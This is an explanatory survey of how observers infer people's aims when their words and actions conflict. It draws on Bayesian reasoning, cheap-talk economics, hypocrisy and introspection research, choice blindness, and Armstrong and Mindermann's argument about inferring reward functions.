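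The evidence against imagining another's viewpoint is stronger. In many of Eyal and colleagues' first 15 experiments, the correct answers did not depend on self-report, since the researchers knew which smiles were posed and which answers were lies. Imagining did not reliably help in those experiments or in the later ones that relied on self-report. Hearing someone speak is not always enough to judge them accurately. In the lie test, people without special instructions judged 4.9 of 10 answers correctly, about what they would get by guessing.

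The finding that asking helps depends entirely on self-report. A wife tells her husband that she would hate a year in Paris, and a few minutes later she marks "strongly disagree". His guess counts as correct if he remembers what she said and she has not changed her answer, whether or not she would enjoy Paris. The experiment shows that people can learn from conversation what someone will say about herself, which is a large part of what most people want to know about their partners. To show that they learn what she wants, researchers would have to score the guesses against something else, such as whether she accepts a job offer in Paris. Eyal and colleagues argue, citing reviews, that people's reports of their conscious beliefs and attitudes predict behaviour better than anything else does.

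## How observers decide when words and actions conflict

People's reports of their attitudes may predict their behaviour well overall but still conflict with it on a particular occasion. For example, a friend says over lunch that she wants to give up sugar, then buys a cake on her way home. An observer who heard the remark and saw the purchase has conflicting evidence about whether she wants to give up sugar.

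In *From inconsistency to hypocrisy*, Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) review research on people who say one thing and do another. They propose that an observer asks whether the words and actions conflict and, if they do, why. Sometimes there is no conflict. A friend who announces a diet and then buys a cake may be buying it for a colleague's birthday, or may have meant to start the diet on Monday. Sometimes observers disagree about whether there is a conflict. William Bennett, an American politician who had edited a book of moral stories, lost 1.4 million dollars gambling in two months. His critics thought this contradicted the virtues he preached, while his defenders pointed out that he had never spoken against gambling.

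If the friend's words and her purchase do conflict, there are four main explanations.

| Explanation | What she wanted when she spoke | What she wanted when she bought the cake | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is insincere | To seem disciplined | Cake | Whether she buys more when nobody she knows is around |
| She is mistaken about herself | Cake, though she believed otherwise | Cake | Whether she has a new excuse each time |
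| She is weak-willed | To give up sugar | To give up sugar, but the cake won | Whether she regrets it or starts avoiding the bakery |
| She has changed her mind | To give up sugar | Cake | Whether she now says so |

The weak-willed friend has the aim she describes but fails to act on it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, her words describe her reward function, and she eats the cake because of a flaw in her planner. The insincere friend and the mistaken one both want cake, and differ only in whether they believe what they say. That difference matters to an observer deciding whether to believe the friend about other things, though not to one deciding whether to serve dessert.

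### Weighing a statement against a purchase

Bayes' rule shows how the evidence combines. To keep the sum short, suppose that only two explanations are possible, that the friend wants to give up sugar but gives in, or that she doesn't want to and says so for show. The observer begins by thinking them equally likely. A friend who wants to give up would say so with a probability of 0.8, and one who doesn't would say so with a probability of 0.4. The first would buy a cake on a given afternoon with a probability of 0.3 and the second with a probability of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but any others would work in the same way:

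$$P(\text{wants to} \mid \text{words}, \text{cake}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 0.43.$$

Now suppose she also pays for a course on giving up sugar. A friend who wants to give up does this with a probability of 0.2, and one who is pretending does it with a probability of 0.02. The probability that she wants to give up sugar therefore rises to 88%.

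| What the observer knows | Probability that she wants to give up sugar |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Her words | 67% |
| The cake | 27% |
| Her words and the cake | 43% |
| Her words, the cake and the course | 88% |
| All of these, and two more cakes | 51% |

The course is strong evidence because a friend who wants to give up is ten times as likely to pay for it as one who is pretending. This ratio matters even though both are unlikely to pay. Her words are only twice as likely from a sincere friend as from a pretender, and eating the cake is a little under three times as likely from a pretender as from a sincere friend. Weak evidence adds up, though, so eating two more cakes would almost cancel the evidence from the course.

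Motive enters the calculation through the 0.4, the chance that a friend who has no wish to give up would say that she does. If she is speaking to a doctor who has just scolded her, that chance might be 0.8. Her words are then no evidence either way, and the probability that she wants to give up stays at 27%, the figure based on the cake alone. If the observer overhears her muttering it when she thinks she is alone, the chance might be 0.1, and the probability is 75% despite the cake.

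The calculation also assumes that, given what she wants, what she says has no bearing on what she then buys. That is doubtful for a pretender, who would avoid buying cake in front of her audience. A cake bought in plain view is therefore weaker evidence against her than one bought in secret. If a pretender who knew the observer was watching would buy it with a probability of only 0.3, the purchase would leave the probability at 67%.

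### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly benefit or harm the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, ask when a listener should believe such a statement from someone who lies whenever lying benefits them. In their first example, a company wants to give a woman called Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. A job that is too easy would bore Sally, and one that is too hard would make her miserable. She has no reason to lie, so the company can just ask her.

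Farrell and Rabin then change the example so that the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily check how well Sally does it. She now wants the job whatever her ability. She would say her ability was high whether or not it was, so a sensible company learns nothing from hearing it. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Sally's claim is self-signalling only in the original example.

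Most real cases lie between the two, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses them. Suppose the friend's wish to give up sugar has a strength between 0 and 1, and the observer thinks every strength equally likely. The friend wants the observer to believe her wish is 0.1 stronger than it is, and she dislikes an estimate above that target as much as one equally far below it. If she named an exact figure, the observer would subtract 0.1, so she would add another 0.1 to make up for it, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

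Vague words can still work. Suppose that she says "a bit" if the strength is below 0.3 and "a lot" if it is above. The observer will take "a bit" to mean 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and "a lot" to mean 0.65. A friend whose wish has a strength of 0.2 would like the observer to think it is 0.3. Of the two readings on offer, 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so she tells the truth. She would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is too big. For a friend at exactly 0.3, who would like the observer to think 0.4, both readings are equally far off, which is why the dividing line falls there. In general, if she wants to exaggerate by $b$, the line between the two messages is at

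$$\tfrac12 - 2b.$$

The more she wants to exaggerate, the fewer people honestly say "a bit". Once $b$ reaches a quarter, no cutoff is possible and her words carry no information.

A speaker who states an intention still has to carry it out. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker is better off doing what she said.

| Statement | Would she want the listener to believe it if it were false? | If the listener believes it, is she better off keeping to it? |
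|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant she is going to, told to someone she wants to eat with | No | Yes |
| That she will hunt stag, told to a fellow hunter | Yes | Yes |
| That she will work hard, told to a partner who shares the proceeds | Yes | No |

In the hunting example, two hunters who both go after stag get 9 each, and two who both go after rabbits get 7 each. If only one goes after stag, that hunter gets nothing and the one hunting rabbits gets 8. A woman who plans to hunt rabbits therefore wants her neighbour to go after stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7, so she would say she was going after stag whatever she planned to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that her announcement is not credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that the two hunters would do better if they talked.

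The friend's remark about sugar resembles the hunter's. She would enjoy being thought disciplined even if she had no wish to give it up, so the remark is not self-signalling. It may be partly self-committing, because friends who believe her will stop offering her cake and will notice when she buys some. People who want help keeping a resolution sometimes announce it for that reason.

Paying for the course is more than cheap talk, but the price alone does not explain why it is convincing. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes signals that cost some senders more than others from "burned money", which costs every sender the same. The course fee is the same for everyone, but paying it still separates the two kinds of friend because the one who wants to give up also gets the course, while the pretender gets only the observer's good opinion. If that opinion were valuable enough, say because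 the friend's employer paid a large bonus to staff who enrolled, pretenders would sign up too. Raising the pretender's chance of enrolling from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers the probability that the friend is sincere from 88% to 60%.

Lying can have drawbacks for the speaker, such as guilt or the risk of exposure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and claims that the listener can verify at the other, where a speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. A friend's claim that she has given up sugar is nearer the verifiable end for someone who shares her kitchen than for someone who sees her once a year.

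The theory never rules out a listener who ignores everything the speaker says, in which case the speaker may as well talk nonsense. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd between people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also admit that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory predicts.

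### How children learn to doubt what people say

Young children rely heavily on words. When someone reports good news in a sad voice, preschoolers tend to judge her mood by the news. In many studies, children do not favor tone or expression over conflicting words until they are about nine or ten, whereas adults routinely do. In 2003, however, Michelle Eskritt and Kang Lee found signs that younger children can use a speaker's actions to correct what she says, if the actions are conspicuous enough.

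Freire, Eskritt and Lee (2004), in *Are Eyes Windows to a Deceiver's Soul?*, showed children a film of an actor who hid a toy in one of three cups, then claimed not to know where it was while looking at one of the cups. In another version, he said it was in one place and looked at another. Four- and five-year-olds followed his eyes to the toy, but three-year-olds did not, much like the three-year-olds who kept believing an adult who misled them about a sticker.

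An experiment by Corriveau, Min and colleagues (2015), *Do as I do, not as I say*, comes closer to the sugar example. Eighty-four children aged four and five watched an adult try to hold out for a reward. Some heard her say beforehand that she intended to, and others did not. She showed them ways of resisting temptation, then either succeeded or gave in. When the children attempted the same task, her success or failure influenced them more than her stated intention. But the experiment tests whom children learn from. A child who wants to resist a treat does better to copy someone who managed it, and can do so without deciding whether an adult who gave in was lying or just weak.

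Children who notice a mismatch may trust the speaker less. *Consistency between verbal and non-verbal affective cues* describes an experiment in which seven- and eight-year-olds chose whom to ask for information. They favoured speakers whose tone had matched their words over new speakers, and showed less preference for speakers whose tone had not matched.

Children take longer to start considering what a speaker stands to gain. In *The Development of Cynicism*, Mills and Keil (2005) told children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade stories with uncertain endings, such as a race too close to call. A character then made a claim that either suited his interests or went against them. The older children were more willing to believe claims that went against the speaker's interests than claims that suited them. In Bayesian terms, they had learned that a runner is much more likely to falsely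 claim he won than to falsely claim he lost.

Their second experiment asked children to explain a false claim. According to the British Psychological Society, even six-year-olds tended to call it a lie when it suited the speaker and a mistake when it did not. Only the 12-year-olds often chose a third explanation, that the speaker's wishes had biased him without his knowing it. So children seem to understand insincerity years before they understand that people can sincerely believe something false because they want it to be true.

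Children also begin to doubt self-praise over the same years. Gail Heyman, Genyue Fu and Kang Lee reported in 2007 that older children in both the United States and China were more sceptical than younger ones when people claimed admirable traits for themselves. Heyman and Cristine Legare had found in 2005 that children's understanding of why people want to look good changes substantially between the ages of seven and ten, and children who do not yet understand that motive have little reason to doubt a boast.

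### Why people condemn hypocrites

Adults often get angry when they catch someone preaching one thing and doing another, and psychologists have used that anger to study how observers interpret the mismatch. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that hypocrites offend people by sending a false signal. Someone who condemns illegal downloading leads listeners to assume that she doesn't do it herself. In the first two of their four studies, people who condemned a behaviour seemed more moral than people who said directly that they behaved morally. One reason may be that listeners discount self-praise but don't notice that criticising others can serve the same purpose.

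If hypocrites offend by deceiving, people should forgive a hypocrite who doesn't deceive. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes how researchers tested this. Participants thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music if the character had condemned the practice than if the character had flatly denied doing it. But when characters condemned a behaviour and admitted that they sometimes did it too, participants judged them no more harshly than people who did it and said nothing. These "honest hypocrites" were just as inconsistent as the others, so inconsistency cannot have been what people minded.

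Effron and colleagues explain more of the pattern by defining hypocrisy as claiming an unearned moral benefit, such as respect or the right to tell others what to do. On their account, observers have little reason to condemn a mismatch they attribute to an obstacle, a change of heart or a weak will. This is why order matters. In one study they review, a student promoted safe sex on campus radio and also failed to practise it. Participants found her more hypocritical if the lapse came after the broadcast. If it came before, they tended to infer that she had learned from it.

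However, condemnation is only an indirect guide to what observers think a person wants. In another study, 75% of students thought it hypocritical of a tattooed parent to forbid her daughter to get a tattoo. Few people would doubt that the parent meant it, but the students questioned her right to give the order. Conversely, overweight people in one study preferred health advice from doctors who rarely exercised, perhaps because these doctors seemed less likely to look down on them.

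What observers infer also depends on their political loyalties and culture. When a political leader did one thing and later argued against it, opponents saw hypocrisy, while supporters saw a change of heart. When the argument came first, even supporters called it hypocrisy. In another study, participants in the United States, India and Taiwan read about an employee whose manager asked him in public to deliver some data by a certain date. He hesitated, looked round at the others present and agreed, then failed to deliver. Americans lost more confidence in his word than the other two groups did. Effron and colleagues suggest that Indian and Taiwanese participants may have taken the hesitation as a refusal, in which case he did roughly what he had told everyone he would do. The researchers also consider that Americans may be readier to treat one broken promise as a sign of character.

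People who agree that someone's words and actions conflict may still judge the conflict differently. In three experiments reported in *Hypocrisy and culture* (Effron, Markus and colleagues, 2018), people judged a misdeed more harshly if it contradicted what the person had preached, but the effect was smaller in Asian samples than in American ones. The researchers argue that people in many Asian and Latin American cultures expect behaviour to change with a person's role and company, so a gap between public words and private acts seems less revealing to them.

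Observers also help create the gaps between words and actions that they condemn. A summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes research by Huppert and colleagues in which people who admitted to a nuanced view of a moral question, such as when it is acceptable to lie, were judged more harshly than hypocrites. If so, speakers have a reason to make their aims sound more absolute than they are, and the friend may say "I'm giving up sugar" when she means that she wants to eat less of it. An observer who allowed for this would read less into her eating a single cake.

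### Models of how adults combine the evidence

Several recent models each describe part of how adults weigh testimony and actions. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) argues that people trust teachers more than lobbyists, and fellow customers more than advertisements, because of the motives they infer. Someone who gains nothing from changing a listener's mind is more likely to say only what she believes. In experiments with models of this kind, people became warier as the speaker's stake grew. The models also allow for a stake so large that a listener ignores the speaker altogether, as happens with the friend's words when she is speaking to her doctor.

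*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) examines how people use behaviour to check a statement about someone's mind. If a man says that his wife believes it might rain, and she leaves the house with an umbrella, his statement becomes more plausible. The model extends inverse planning by inferring which beliefs would make her actions sensible and then checking whether those beliefs fit the statement. An observer can likewise treat "she wants to give up sugar" as a hypothesis that her shopping supports or undermines.

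Other people's wishes make an action harder to interpret. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), American participants read stories about two people and some food, and rated how much the two would like the food before and after learning what they did. The first study had two parts, with 481 and 237 participants. As inverse planning predicts, participants inferred that the characters liked a food more when they ate it, especially if doing so took more effort. How close the two characters were also changed what participants concluded about liking and effort. Eating a cake your grandmother baked is different from buying one, and observers apparently make some allowance for such differences.

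People can also tell a machine what they want and then choose differently. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked people to describe their attitude to risk in written instructions for an AI agent and to make a series of choices between pairs of lotteries. The choices were a better guide to their preferences, but when the two conflicted, an agent given both followed the instructions. The participants had no obvious reason to try to impress the agent, so this gap differs from hypocrisy. They may have found it hard to put their attitude to risk into words.

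### Whether actions speak louder than words

Some evidence supports the saying that actions speak louder than words. The preschoolers learned more from whether the adult held out than from what she had announced, and lottery choices were a better guide than written descriptions of them. Actions also tend to take more effort or money than statements. Buying a course, for example, is usually harder than talking about one. But lottery choices have an advantage when the task is to predict more lottery choices, just as words had an advantage in the experiments that scored observers against people's own accounts of themselves.

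Some actions take almost as little commitment as talking. Buying one cake costs a few pounds, and the person may do it absent-mindedly or because somebody asked her to. Observers seem to allow for this, and they generally infer a stronger preference when someone turns down the standard option than when someone accepts it, since people may accept it for other reasons. People can also act to mislead. When people steal a snack in an experiment and expect a detective to study the scene, they change their movements to point suspicion elsewhere.

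*Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, an online essay, argues that people apply the saying too readily. Only some gaps between words and actions suggest that the speaker is lying, but according to the essay, most people discount a hypocrite's advice by reflex. The honest hypocrites are a partial counterexample, since participants did make an exception for them. Even so, an adult who has smoked for 30 years and urges a teenager not to start may be giving excellent advice, and his smoking is no evidence that he is insincere.

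A statement can even outweigh a costly action. Suppose the friend has paid for her course, so the observer is 88% sure she wants to give up sugar. She then confesses that she only enrolled to please her doctor. A pretender might admit this one time in four, but someone who really wanted to give up sugar would say it perhaps one time in a hundred. Although the confession is only words, it lowers the probability from 88% to 23% because it contradicts the impression she paid to create. The older children in Mills and Keil's study would have believed her for the same reason.

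## How reliable people's reports of their own aims are

The friend who admitted she had enrolled on the sugar course only to please her doctor had no obvious reason to lie, but she could still have been wrong about her motive. When people talk about their own behaviour, they make claims about what they wanted, what led them to act and what they will do next. Psychologists have tested each kind of claim and found that people are much more accurate about some than others.

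### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

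In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent or their mothers used it.

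Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking people to rate a woman they had read about, and then to estimate how much particular facts about her had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read about her, guessed the effects of the same facts. For ratings of her intelligence, both groups were almost perfectly accurate. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the raters' estimates bore almost no relation to the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

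This evidence has limits that matter for goal attribution. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. They also accept that people know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does, and may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. A woman who picks the right-hand stockings can be wrong about why they seemed best and still be right that she was trying to pick the best.

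People sometimes know more about the causes of their own choices than Nisbett and Wilson allowed. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a third study, in which people chose between real films, it was 0.57. The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned more for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants were not simply inferring their weights from their own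 choices.

These conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and listed the features for them. In the two studies of homes, about half the participants relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, though the correlations stayed high when these participants were excluded. Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

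People's accounts of their aims look less reliable for a more important decision, choosing a school. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* finds that about 16% of parents' choices between schools would have been different if they had followed the weights they claimed to use, though most would have been the same.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also explain a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but three times with each person he used a card trick to hand over the one they had rejected.

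Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they reported only afterwards are included. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding the picture of a solemn woman, so they had kept some trace of their original reasons. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

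The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of answers written by an AI system and noticed only 9% of 200 swaps.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice a swap but keep quiet. They ran a computer version of the task with 41 people and colour photographs. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps during the experiment. When they were told about the swaps afterwards and shown all the pairs, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures they did not object to, as pupils do when people are surprised. Many said they had thought they pressed the wrong key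 or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

In a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces like those in the original study, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Some of these later answers may be guesses, since someone who knows that swaps took place can suspect any picture she doesn't like. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not apply fully to experiments that use magic tricks, which are more convincing than a computer that seems to have made a mistake. They have shown that the original figures underestimate what people know about their choices, but not by how much.

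Whether participants noticed the swap matters less to someone who has to rely on what people say. A participant who sees the swap and politely invents reasons for a choice they didn't make misleads the experimenter as much as one who sees nothing. People seem to object more readily, though, when they are confident of their choice. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps.

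### Failing to do what one intended

Statements about the future are easier to check, because an observer can wait to see what the person does. McDermott (2016) cites a review by Paschal Sheeran that found an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour. But this does not show how much the intentions contributed to the behaviour. People who already run every week tend to intend to run next week, and would probably run even if nobody had asked about their intentions.

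Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. In 2012, Ryan Rhodes and Lisa Dickau found a weaker effect in experiments on exercise, where intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. Even these figures may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour, since a treatment can change behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do something.

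People's statements that they won't do something predict their behaviour better than statements that they will. Prestwich et al. (2015) describe how Sheeran and Sheina Orbell sorted people by whether they had intended to act and whether they did. In Sheeran's review, about 53% of those who intended to do something did it, compared with 7% of those who did not intend to. If half of a group say they will go for a health check and half say they won't, these rates imply that 30% will go. An observer who hears one person say "I will" can raise the estimate for that person from 30% to 53%, and one who hears "I won't" can lower it to 7%.

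People who failed to act may still have reported their intentions accurately. A man who says on Monday that he intends to run on Thursday is describing his intention on Monday, which can be real even if he later forgets, hurts his knee or changes his mind. An observer who treated every failure as a false report would conclude that he never wanted to run, and would stop offering him the help he needs. The experiments support the ordinary view that such statements report real intentions, because changing what people say they intend usually changes what they do, though by a smaller amount.

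A failure to act can still be evidence that someone's report of an intention was false. If the man had free time, good weather and a friend at the door, and stayed in without regret, it is more likely that he never intended to run. But an observer has to learn about those circumstances first, often by asking him.

### Economists on talk and choice

Many economists have avoided the question of whether people's reports are reliable by relying on their choices instead. Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference from 1938 onwards. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe its promise as deriving a person's preferences directly from their choices. On this theory, a shopper who buys apples when she could have had pears for the same price reveals a preference for apples, even if she says she prefers pears.

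Amartya Sen objected in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973) that economists' practice of inferring preferences from behaviour had undermined talking as a way of learning about other people. He thought they exaggerated the difficulties of introspection and conversation, and underestimated the difficulty of making those inferences.

One of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they follow a moral rule against betrayal. An economist who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. But each may care only about his own sentence and refuse to break the rule, as he could easily explain.

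The case against relying on what people say is strongest where money is involved. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined studies of how people value goods and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three when the payment was hypothetical. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues selected studies more strictly, using 83 comparisons from 28 studies that had asked for hypothetical and real payments in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people said they would pay £13.50 for something that actually sold for £10. A few much larger gaps raised the average to 2.6.

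These gaps show that people are poor at predicting what they will pay, but they may still be right about what they like. If someone overstates the value of two paintings by the same proportion, she still ranks them correctly. A woman who says she would give £20 to protect a wetland may also be expressing how much she approves of protecting it. What she actually pays also depends on how much money she has that week, so it is an imperfect measure of her wishes too.

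### When the question shapes the answer

People sometimes form a view while they are answering, so they have no earlier view to report accurately. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 54% of Americans said yes when asked whether to forbid speeches against democracy, while 75% said no when asked whether to allow them. Both answers favor the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow".

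The order of questions also affects people's answers. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters. About 36% agreed when this question came first, and 73% agreed when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The question about American reporters presumably made people think about fairness, so the two groups gave different answers without either misreporting its opinion.

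Paul Slovic argued in "The Construction of Preference" (1995) that people often build their preferences when someone asks for them. His main evidence was a set of experiments with gambles, one of them in a Las Vegas casino. The first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but nearly nine in ten of those who chose the first asked a higher price for the second. Slovic's explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose, and about the size of the prize when they set a price.

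This problem affects revealed preference as much as surveys, because the gamblers were playing for real money. An economist who watched them choose and one who watched them set prices would reach opposite conclusions about the same person.

Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct them from reasons and values, which suggests asking about those as well. A woman may have no settled preference between two flats until she has to choose, but already know that she wants a short journey to work and a quiet street.

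Giving an answer can also change what a person wants. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in choice-blindness experiments can come to like the option that the experimenter swapped in, so their false report becomes partly true.

Asking about an intention can have a similar effect. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found that American households that had answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a car were about a third more likely to buy one than households that had not. People with little intention of buying became less likely to buy when they answered repeatedly. Sarah Wilding and colleagues combined 94 tests of such effects in 2016 and found that answering questions about a behaviour increased it by an average of only 0.14 standard deviations,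 with smaller effects in more carefully controlled studies.

Asking people what they intend has a small effect on what they then do, which can make their reports look more reliable than they are when researchers check them against behavior. Pierre Chandon, Morwitz and Werner Reinartz estimated in 2005 that the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among consumers who had taken part in a survey than among similar consumers who had not.

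### When to trust a sincere report

The accuracy of a sincere report depends on what it is about and when the person makes it. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become less accurate with time, because people forget what influenced them and fill the gap with a stock explanation. They expected people to be right about a cause when it was conspicuous, it was the kind of thing that usually has that effect, and few other plausible causes were present. A woman can say accurately why she dislikes a stranger who has just hit her. People are also good at describing decisions that follow rules they have learned, as when a mechanic says what made him suspect the ignition.

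| What the person reports | More reliable when | Less reliable when |
|---|---|---|
| What she is trying to do | She is doing it now or has just done it | She is looking back over months or years |
| Why she chose something | The reason was conspicuous, or she knew she would have to explain | The cause was something trivial, such as the order of the options |
| What she will do | She says she won't, or the action is within her control | The action takes effort, or competes with a habit |
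| What she would pay | She is ranking several things | She names an exact sum and nothing depends on it |
| Which option she prefers | She cares about the choice and the options differ clearly | She is nearly indifferent and the question is new to her |

By these standards, Alice's confession that she was hoping to lose the poker hand is a reliable kind of report, because it concerns her own aim in something she has just done and the two possible aims were very different. Her friend should put less trust in her account of why she thought Bob had the tens. She may cite his confidence because people expect confidence to give a player away, when she was really responding to something she never noticed.

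## Whether speech escapes the impossibility result

Speaking is something Alice does, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward function can fit her behaviour also covers everything she would ever say, to whom, and how she would answer any question. It applies to her confession too, even though the friend who hears it seems to have something that an observer of the poker hand lacks.

The negated pair of planner and reward function also fits what Alice says. On the sensible account, she wants money, is fairly good at getting it, and tells her friends so because she likes to be honest with them. On the negated account, she wants to lose money and deceive her friends, and she fails at both. She calls when, given her aim, she should fold, and when she tries to lie about what she wants, the truth comes out. On both accounts she says the same words in the same tone, including when she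 swears that she means them.

### What the sincerity assumption adds

The observer above is 90% confident that Alice wants money and 10% confident that she wants Bob. After calling, Alice says "I am playing to win." If she would be equally likely to say this whichever she wanted, the observer should remain 90% confident that she wants money. This is probably the case if Bob can hear her, since he would enjoy winning less if he knew she had let him win. Armstrong notes that people have strong reasons to mislead others about both poker strategy and sexual desire.

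Now suppose that she says it in private to a friend, and that the observer makes the sincerity assumption, which is that speakers usually say what they believe about their own aims. An Alice who wants money would say she was playing to win nine times in ten, and an Alice who wants Bob one time in twenty. Then

$$P(\text{money} \mid \text{statement}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.81}{0.815} \approx 0.99.$$

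A second observer who began at 50% would move to about 95%. The call left the two observers 40 percentage points apart, and the statement brings them within five. Testimony can therefore make people agree even if they started with different expectations, as long as they trust the speaker to a similar degree. If an observer at 50% thought Alice would say the same thing nine times in ten even if she wanted Bob, that observer would stay at 50%.

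The result depends on the figure of one in twenty. An observer might estimate it by counting how often lovesick players claim to be playing to win, but he would first have to know which players were lovesick. He could judge that from what they did later, if he assumed that people pursue their aims sensibly, or from what they admitted later, if he assumed that they were sincere.

Experience cannot distinguish the negated pair from the sensible pair, because by construction each sentence is equally probable under both. Only an assumption can separate them, and Armstrong describes two equivalent ways to add one. The observer can start with a lower probability for the negated pair, or can make an extra adjustment against it after seeing the evidence.

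An observer who takes Alice's statement that she wants money to be true can rule out all the absurd pairs described earlier, in which she is indifferent to everything, wants only to do whatever she does, or hates money. But assuming that her statements are true settles only her preferences about the things she mentions. The observer could still believe that she wants the things she has mentioned so far and otherwise wants only to do whatever she does.

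### Stated regret and the trouble with checking

Armstrong's first candidate for such an assumption was that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. One part of her reward function, $\alpha$, covers the gift and is positive if she prefers the sword. Another part covers what she says. She did not choose the gift, so her remarks are her only behaviour. They limit how much she can like or dislike making each remark, but they don't limit $\alpha$. If her expressions of regret are accurate, $\alpha$ must be positive.

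Her saying that she wants the sword does not tell the observer how rational she is. She may like telling the truth and do so. Or she may always do the opposite of what would serve her, in which case she wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but ends up telling the truth. Armstrong then lets her try to get the sword. If she tries and says afterwards that she wanted it, the second explanation needs a planner that is good at getting swords and bad at lying, which is more complicated than one that is good at both. Simplicity alone could not pick out the sensible pair of planner and preferences, but it begins to favour that pair once the observer trusts what she says.

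Armstrong doesn't think the assumption about regret always holds. For example, someone who receives a present from a beloved but formal relative will say she is happy with it whatever she thinks. The assumption would therefore need a description of when it applies, and with a long list of exceptions it would lose the advantage of being simple. A commenter added that some people might regret every choice they make, so we couldn't learn their preferences from their regret.

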